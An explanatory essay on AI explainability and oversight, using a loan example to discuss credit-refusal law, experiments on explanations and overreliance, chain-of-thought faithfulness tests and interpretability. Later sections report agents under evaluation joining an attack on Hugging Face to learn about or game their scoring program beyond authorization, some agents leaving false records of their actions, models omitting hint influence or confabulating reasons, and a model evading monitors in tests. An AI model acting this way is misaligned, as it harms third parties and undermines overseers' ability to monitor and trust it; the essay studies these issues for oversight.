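American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

These reasons are closer to attributions than to counterfactuals. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to find them in a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. If Ben's figures before the agency's error are typical of people who just pass, the two methods give different reasons for Anna's refusal.

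| Anna compared with | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (average score 93) | −10 | −15 | −6 | Missed payments |
| Applicants who just pass (100) | −20 | −15 | −3 | Income |

The second method is more useful to Anna because it compares her with people who got the loan. But the lender may use either method, and the commentary doesn't require the lender to say how a factor counted against her or how much it would have to change. A notice that lists "income" and "missed payments" could be lawful without telling her that she needs 59,000 euros.

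American law does more for someone in Ben's position. If a lender relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency and tell the applicant about their right to get a free copy and dispute errors. Ben could find the extra missed payment this way without any explanation of the model.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the closest item on a sample form if it isn't the real reason. These circulars interpret the law rather than create it, and the Bureau can withdraw them, as it did with 67 guidance documents of various kinds in May 2025. The duty to give the specific principal reasons would remain, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. A lender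 that can't tell which factors led its neural network to refuse Anna can't meet that duty.

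## Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

A lender that can list the main reasons for Anna's refusal can show them to the loan officer who reviews her file, and the officer might then notice a mistake by the model. To test this, researchers ask two groups of people to judge the same cases with the same model outputs, but show only one group the explanations. The explanations help people oversee the model if the group that sees them accepts more of the right outputs and rejects more of the wrong ones.

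Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a model's wrong output and underreliance when they reject a correct one. A common cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much.

### Why average accuracy can hide the problem

Suppose the loan model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and an officer can accept or reverse each decision. An explanation makes the model more convincing, so the officer accepts more of its decisions, whether they are right or wrong.

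| What the officer sees | Right decisions accepted (of 80) | Wrong decisions reversed (of 20) | Correct results (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| Output and explanation | 74 | 4 | 78 |

The officer does equally well in both cases, but with the explanation 16 of the model's mistakes get through instead of 10. An experiment that reported only average accuracy would find that the explanation made no difference. In general, the officer's accuracy is

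$$p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

where $p$ is the share of outputs that are right, $a$ is the share of right outputs the officer accepts, and $r$ is the share of wrong outputs the officer rejects. When the model is right 80% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in $a$ makes up for a loss of four points in $r$.

The balance changes if the model gets worse. If drift lowered its accuracy to 60% and the officer's habits stayed the same, the officer would be right 71% of the time with the output alone and 63.5% of the time with the explanation. The explanation would therefore do the most damage after the model had drifted, when the lender needed its staff to notice the problem.

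Luck also complicates the scoring. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications for which a model makes the same recommendation. One borrower defaults and the other repays. Scoring by outcome means the loan officer was right to follow the model in one case and wrong in the other, although the applications were the same. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people rely on the model when it is more likely than they are to be right. Most experiments still score by outcome, which is reasonable when they average over many cases.

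### Early experiments

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, recruited 300 people online. Half judged from census data whether a person had a high income, and the other half judged from the COMPAS data whether a defendant would reoffend. Each participant saw 50 cases and learned after each answer whether it was correct. A third of the participants worked without a model, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a short rule listing input values that were enough to produce the prediction, whatever the other inputs were.

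On the income task, people who saw the prediction did better than people without a model, but adding the explanation made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the explanation helped significantly. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some sense of when the model was mistaken, but the explanation did not improve that sense. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the model, and 10 of those 14 had no explanation.

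With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. It does show why the comparison group matters. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that if their only comparison group had been people working without the model, they would have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

Readable models did not solve the problem either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Fok and Weld list this study among those in which explanations did not lead people to agree with a model when it was right and disagree when it was wrong. They also cite it as evidence that people decide no better with a readable model than with post-hoc explanations of an opaque one. Rudin may still be right that operators can troubleshoot a readable model more easily, because a developer who studies a model for weeks is doing a different job from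 someone pricing one apartment.

In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people used a model's help to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, with the influential words highlighted, and to answer logic questions, with written reasons provided. People and model together did better than either alone, but this was also true of people who saw only the model's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

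DARPA's research programme also funded a comparison of explanation formats, which Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. They had 124 people watch a program play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. Each person saw either a saliency map of the program's focus, bars showing its predicted rewards, both, or neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the program's move before seeing it, and at the end they described how it made its decisions.

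Only the people who saw both explanations described the program significantly better than those who saw none. The reward bars helped people predict the next move more than the saliency map did, but success varied greatly between decisions in every group, and people showed no sign of improving with practice. The experiment measured how well people understood the program and did not test whether they would have stopped a bad move.

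### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

Most of these participants were not experts in the task. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on people doing something close to their own jobs. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a model's score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). One group also saw a heatmap that highlighted where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

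Workers with heatmaps had a median error rate five times lower and took no longer, at about five seconds per image. Their average accuracy, counting faultless and defective boards equally, was 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for workers with the score alone and 95.6% for the model by itself. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their accuracy, measured the same way, was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without.

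| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: right outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory heatmaps pass both parts of the test, but the evidence that they help workers catch errors is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the model's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. On average, workers with the score alone overruled 4.3 of those five outputs, and workers with heatmaps overruled 4.8. Most of the improvement came from the other 195 boards, where workers with the score alone overruled about 13 correct outputs on average and workers with heatmaps overruled about 3. Without a heatmap to show where to look, a worker who sees a low score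 but can't find the defect may approve the board anyway. Workers with heatmaps found 93% of the defective boards, compared with 82% for workers with the score alone.

The radiologists' results look more like the loan officer's in the calculation above. With heatmaps, they followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their overall performance improved because the model was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. The drop from 57.7% to 50.8% could be chance, since the model was wrong on only five X-rays, but the experiment provides no evidence that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the model's errors.

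Doctors can also do worse because of an explanation. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the model recommended the wrong treatment and gave an easily understood explanation, their choices were significantly less accurate. The paper lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight among its "flawed assumptions", because a coherent explanation can give people false confidence in a system when a case is unusual.

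### Answers that a person can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that this is why some explanations help and most do not. In their main example, a model's answer is that a maze has a way through, and its explanation is a drawing of the path. Finding a path can take a long time, but anyone can follow the drawn one with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in mathematics also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

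An assistant can then be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose a person can identify 80% of a set of images correctly without help, and a model identifies only 10% but gives reasons that let the person recognise every correct answer. The person accepts those and works out the rest, which raises their accuracy to

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$$

Attributions rarely let people check a model's answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a model labels a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible, and a person has to read the whole review to find that out. Highlighting works well for a question like where Albert Einstein was born, if the highlighted sentence names the town and comes from a trusted source.

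An attribution can still expose an obvious fault, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But Fok and Weld think this seldom helps with a single decision. The explanation for a wrong prediction often sounds sensible, and a prediction based on a bad reason may still be right. Someone who spots the bad reason still has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

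This account fits the factory results well. A worker who knows where to look can compare the board with the faultless one and see that a component is missing. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow may still not know whether it is a lesion. Senoner and colleagues did not test this difference, so it is only a plausible reason why the heatmaps helped the factory workers catch errors but not the radiologists.

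The account suggests that explanations of the loan model's scores can help staff catch errors in an applicant's file, but can't help them much with errors in the prediction. An officer who compares the breakdown of Ben's score with his payment history can find the double-counted payment and correct it. The officer can't use Anna's breakdown to check whether she would repay, because that also depends on events that no file records.

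Fok and Weld's evidence is suggestive but not independent of their theory. They list 29 experimental results and ask whether people and model together did better than either alone, a stricter standard than doing better than people who see only the output. In 21 cases, people and model together did not. In three, including both of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, they did, but would have done so without the explanations. The remaining five, all clear successes, are the only results for which Fok and Weld judge that the explanations allowed verification. But Fok and Weld made these judgements after the results were known, and some are close calls. They count written reasons as unverifiable in one experiment with questions about long documents, and as verifiable in another where people could discuss the reasons with the model. A stronger test would classify the explanations before running the experiments.

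Their account also makes faithfulness less important for a single decision. If the path through the maze is valid, it doesn't matter whether the model found it that way. Faithfulness still matters to a developer who has to repair the model. An explanation that is good for checking a decision may be useless for repairing the model, and vice versa.

### Recent experiments with language models

Language models can supply evidence that people can check, such as quotations from web pages. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used such evidence to study how people check facts. Their assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict on whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while people working alone averaged 75.1%. But people did better than the assistant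 on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the researchers looked for a form of help that would make people more accurate on those.

Different groups saw different parts of the assistant's output. When the assistant's verdict was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations were right more often than people without help (79.3%, compared with 71.3%). When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64.0%, compared with 61.5%, not a significant difference). People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out, as in the loan officer's case, and this group's overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

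This compares people who saw quotations with people who had no help, but the group with quotations was also significantly more accurate overall than a group that saw the assistant's verdict and confidence. The result supports Fok and Weld's advice to give people something they can check. It is weaker evidence that explanations help people catch errors, because the people with quotations never saw the verdict and so had no error to catch. The quotations may also have been sound in many cases where the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them.

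The benefit did not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of participants, who had more practice by then, average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. An operator who tested a display on new staff could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about experienced staff.

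In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of help on a wider range of problems, including science questions, long texts and conversations in which someone might be lying. People saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On questions where the model was least confident, this raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain over people without help was 17.4 percentage points when the model's main answer was right and 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong.

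The second answer could have helped people avoid the model's mistakes, but they tended to fixate on the first and disregard the second, even when the second was correct. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by pointing to one hypothesis about a long text. On tedious questions, people relied on them without checking. The participants were not experts, and stronger models than GPT-5-mini now exist, so the results might differ for experts using a current model.

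Of these studies, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing explanations directly. All 208 participants saw a claim, a model's verdict and the model's certainty, and could open two documents on which the verdict was based. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons the model was more or less certain. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The model's verdict was correct for half of the eight claims.

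| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. People rated the written explanations as helpful, but relied on the model about as much without them. Participants often opened the documents, and 64% opened both for every claim. People without a written explanation opened more documents, so they may have compensated by reading the evidence themselves.

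Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence is key to how people judge such a system. That is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had the documents, so the results can't show how much the documents improved decisions. Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated a document as more credible because it contained statistics.

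An operator can also use a model's confidence to decide which cases to give to people. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the assistant judged the sentences it was confident about, and a majority vote of people decided the other 280. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% for the assistant alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people had quotations. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 percentage points from dividing the work in a similar way, because GPT-5-mini was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On questions about deception, its confidence predicted whether an answer was right no better than chance.

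### Time, authority, competence and feedback

A checkable explanation is useless if the person reading it has no time to check it or no power to act. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the program's choice, but according to the European Union's paper on oversight, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. An accurate explanation of each classification would not have removed these obstacles.

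In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

A competent overseer knows both the subject and what the overseer's job is. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to use them in their decisions, and some followed them uncritically. Competence can also fade if the system does most of the work. The supervisor's paper cites a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automation leaves people with the impossible task of checking a machine that the operator installed because it does the job better than they do.

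A set procedure can make explanations more useful. Dodge and colleagues adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which soldiers discuss what should have happened, what did happen and why. One group reviewing a game-playing program wrote down what they thought it should do, watched what it did, read the explanation and suggested changes. Another group had the same explanations but no procedure. The group with the procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the other group, and a larger share of its reports were real flaws. It also found significantly more of the program's ten known flaws. This is some of the clearest evidence that people can learn to find a system's errors with the help of explanations, although the participants studied recorded games and did not have to make decisions in real time.

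Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the model's output can also reduce overreliance, because they have to think about the case first. This takes more time and effort, so a lender could reserve it for large loans or for applicants close to the 100-point threshold.

Overseers also need to find out whether they were right. Alufaisan and colleagues' participants learned the correct answer within seconds, but a loan officer may have to wait years. The supervisor's paper recommends regular audits and feedback from the people affected. The lender could test whether its officers' oversight has any effect, as Wilson and colleagues ask, by adding applications with known mistakes, such as a double-counted payment, to their normal work. If it showed the breakdown of the score to only half the officers, it could compare how many mistakes each half caught and how many sound decisions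 each reversed.

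## Language models that state their own reasons

A loan officer can read the breakdown of Anna's score but can't ask it questions. If the lender had a language model review the applications, the officer could ask it, "Why did you recommend refusing Anna?" and get an answer in plain English. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It can also work as an agent, taking a series of actions such as requesting a credit report, comparing it with Anna's bank statements and drafting a letter to her. The lender may then have to explain hundreds of steps instead of one score.

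This makes explanations much easier to get without making them more trustworthy. The model answers the officer's question the same way it produced the recommendation, by predicting text. An answer such as "Her two missed payments suggest that she may default" is a second output, and it is not guaranteed to describe correctly how the model arrived at the recommendation.

### Reasons before and after a decision

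Many current models write out their steps before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats it separately from other free-text explanations and warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision.

The order matters because the model predicts each word from all the text so far. Reasons that the officer asks for after the recommendation can't have influenced it. The model may produce a reason that fits Anna's file, which a person could do without ever seeing the recommendation. A chain of thought comes before the recommendation, so the recommendation can depend on it. If the model writes that Anna has 62 points and needs 100, it can use those numbers in the next step.

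A model may not use the reasoning it writes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by cutting a model's reasoning short or adding mistakes to it, then checking whether the answer changed. This resembles a deletion test for attributions. If someone changes Anna's 62 points to 102 in the reasoning and the model still recommends refusal, the written number probably didn't determine the recommendation. The researchers found that smaller models often reasoned more faithfully than larger ones, and that models were less faithful on easier addition problems. This makes sense, because a model that can do a sum without writing it down needs the written steps less.

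The difficulty of the task also seems to matter. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), several studies found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. In other cases it can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has reached an answer. An operator can therefore expect to learn more from the reasoning behind a complicated series of actions than from the reasoning behind a quick judgement.

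### Planting a reason and looking for it

Researchers can also plant a reason and check whether the model reports it. In the standard test, they add a hint to a question, find the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how often its reasoning mentions the hint. The approach goes back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), that study showed that models can rationalise answers they took from superficial cues.

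Suppose the lender runs its language model on 100 files, first as they are and then with an added note that a senior colleague would approve the loan. Without the note, the model recommends approval for 60 applicants and refusal for 40. The lender sets the 60 aside, because the note agrees with what the model recommended anyway. Among the other 40, the note turns 20 refusals into approvals. One of the 20 is Anna's. The new reasoning praises her four years in the same job and doesn't mention the note, but those four years were also in her file the first time, when the model recommended refusal. The lender reads the reasoning for all 20 and finds that 5 mention the note as a reason:

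$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hint}} = \frac{5}{20} = 25\%$$

The lender should also run the unchanged files twice, since some of the 20 recommendations might have changed by chance.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether two models trained to reason at length before answering would mention hints that had changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

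Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public, using the same six kinds of hint. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The share of these cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

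The rate also depends on the type of hint. In Young's experiment it was 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion, as the colleague's note does, and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A lender that tested its model only with misleading notes might therefore greatly overestimate how often the reasoning mentions helpful ones.

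These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a simple keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A keyword search cannot establish this, because a text can mention a hint without treating it as a reason, and a final answer may leave out most of the reasoning anyway. But the gap shows that an operator who sees only the final answer misses much of the evidence.

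### What silence can prove

The officer has a good lead if the reasoning mentions the note, but she learns much less if it doesn't. Suppose again that the note changes the recommendation in 20 of 100 files, and that the reasoning never mentions the note in the other 80. The table shows how often the note changed the recommendation in files where the reasoning doesn't mention it.

| Faithfulness rate | Silent files that the note changed | All silent files | Chance that the note changed a silent file |
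|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | 95 | 16% |
| 40% | 12 | 92 | 13% |
| 90% | 2 | 82 | 2% |

Before reading the model's stated reasons, the officer might put the chance that the note influenced its answer at 20%. If the faithfulness rate is 25%, finding no mention of the note lowers that chance only to 16%. If the rate is 90%, finding no mention is reassuring, but the officer can rely on that rate only if the hidden influence resembles the hints in the test, and she must have thought of the influence to check for it.

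*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought that omits a reason can be correct but incomplete rather than unfaithful, as when a loan officer gives two of her three reasons. To separate the two possibilities, the researchers had small models answer the same hinted question many times and measured how often at least one of several explanations mentioned the hint. When one model gave 16 explanations for a question with a hint attributed to a professor, at least one mentioned the hint in close to 90% of cases. The other models stayed below 50%.

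This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help an operator much. If each explanation has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is already

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 89\%$$

An officer who reads one explanation of Anna's refusal would still usually miss the hint. The officer could ask the model for 16 explanations, but an agent that has already acted has only one record of how it came to act.

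A hint may also affect the answer without appearing as a separate step. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that it slightly biases many sentences, each of which looks reasonable. To test this, researchers stop the reasoning at different points, let the model continue many times from each, and see where the likely answer changes. In Anna's case, the note might make the model more likely to write about her steady job than about her missed payments. Both facts are true, and mentioning either would not look suspicious.

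Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between answers. A model might answer yes to both "Does Anna earn more than Ben?" and "Does Ben earn more than Anna?", and support each answer with a different argument. Models that reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

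### Asking why agents attacked a company

Chains of thought can be useful for monitoring even if they leave things out, because an operator can still notice a stated plan to cheat. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that monitoring them helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour in its models. In a 2025 paper, several OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called this monitoring valuable but "fragile".

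A 2026 investigation shows what people can learn from such records after something goes wrong. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

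Investigators couldn't determine the agents' purpose from the attack alone, because agents that wanted the answers to their tasks might have searched the same private data as agents that wanted to know how a program would score them. The investigators therefore had an AI model classify the reasons stated by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could give more than one reason: 97 said they wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 said they wanted task solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main reason was learning about the scoring program for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

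The transcripts also helped explain why the scoring program mattered so much. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to pass anyway, and in their reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would check how they got their results. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check.

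Operators need this kind of diagnosis to make a repair. It suggests removing the impossible tasks, a fix that would be hard to think of from the attack alone. It also suggests that clearer instructions would not have been enough, because agents often acknowledged that they were acting outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

The evidence for the motive has several weaknesses. Most transcripts were very long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them, and they had no time to check its classification of motives in detail. They found it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, although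 all the cases they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI also removed some details from the published report, but METR states that these details were not important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The most serious gap is that the investigators could not run the main model again, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They couldn't give it the same task with an accurate description of the scoring program and see whether it still joined the attack. That experiment would have tested the stated motive as the hint test does. The agents' behavior did give the motive some support independent of their chains of thought. Before the attack, most of their shared work went into ways of fooling the evaluation, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out how the evaluation worked.

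### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

Investigators may learn less from the reasoning of future models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a behaviour from the records a model leaves, including its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed model card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

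OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. These tests don't show that Astra does this in ordinary use, and OpenAI reports that it is less likely overall than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. When a monitor reads less informative reasoning, fewer flags alone could mean either that the model misbehaves less or that it leaves less evidence. An operator who replaces a model should therefore retest the monitor by giving the new model tasks with known faults and counting how many the monitor catches.

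OpenAI describes monitoring as "an additional layer of protection" and relies mainly on training models not to misbehave. It also wants ways to check a model besides reading its chain of thought. A lender taking this approach could use the model's stated reasons to decide when to review Anna's file, but it would still need spending limits, restricted access to accounts and tests of the model's decisions, even when those reasons showed no problem.

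Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times, so a model can do more of its work without writing anything down. The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

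### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for reasons in the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes Anna's file, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts, such as France or a missed payment. In the simplest case, a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ of length 1, and the model's activations $h$ contain it with strength $h \cdot v$. Researchers can remove it by calculating

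$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

and letting the model continue from $h'$. Suppose the lender's model approves Anna after reading the colleague's note, but its reasoning doesn't mention the note. If removing the pattern for the colleague's opinion turns the approval back into a refusal, and removing other patterns of similar strength doesn't, the lender has good evidence that the note made the difference.

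In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a small reasoning model for a haiku about a quark and added the concept "antibiotic" to its internal state. Even after a warning about the true topic, the model falsely stated in its reasoning that the user had first asked about a quark and then corrected this to antibiotics. It then wrote the poem about antibiotics. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have blamed the user for a change that the researchers had made inside the model.

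A larger study from July 2026 by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, looked for concepts that a model can put into words. The study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a set of internal patterns called the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by contrasting thoughts that people can describe and use deliberately with automatic processes, such as adjusting their posture. *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary of the research, gives the example of France. Once the pattern for France is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

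The researchers tested the role of these patterns by preventing Claude from using the J-space. Claude still conversed normally but lost what the summary calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". This is stronger evidence than finding that the patterns appear whenever the model does such tasks, because a mere by-product could appear then too. But blocking the whole J-space shows only that the model needs it for certain kinds of work. To explain one recommendation, the lender would have to change a single pattern and see whether that recommendation changed.

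A factor's absence from the J-space also doesn't show that it had no effect on the model's output. According to the summary, most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and writing fluently, doesn't involve the J-space. Even if the colleague's note never appeared there, it could have influenced the recommendation by another route.

Outside experts have examined the work but have not independently repeated it. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists whose field supplied the theory behind the work, comment on it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response.

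An operator also needs access to a model's activations to use such methods. A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can record and change the activations, but one that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text. The second lender would have to ask the developer to investigate, as METR had to ask OpenAI for transcripts.
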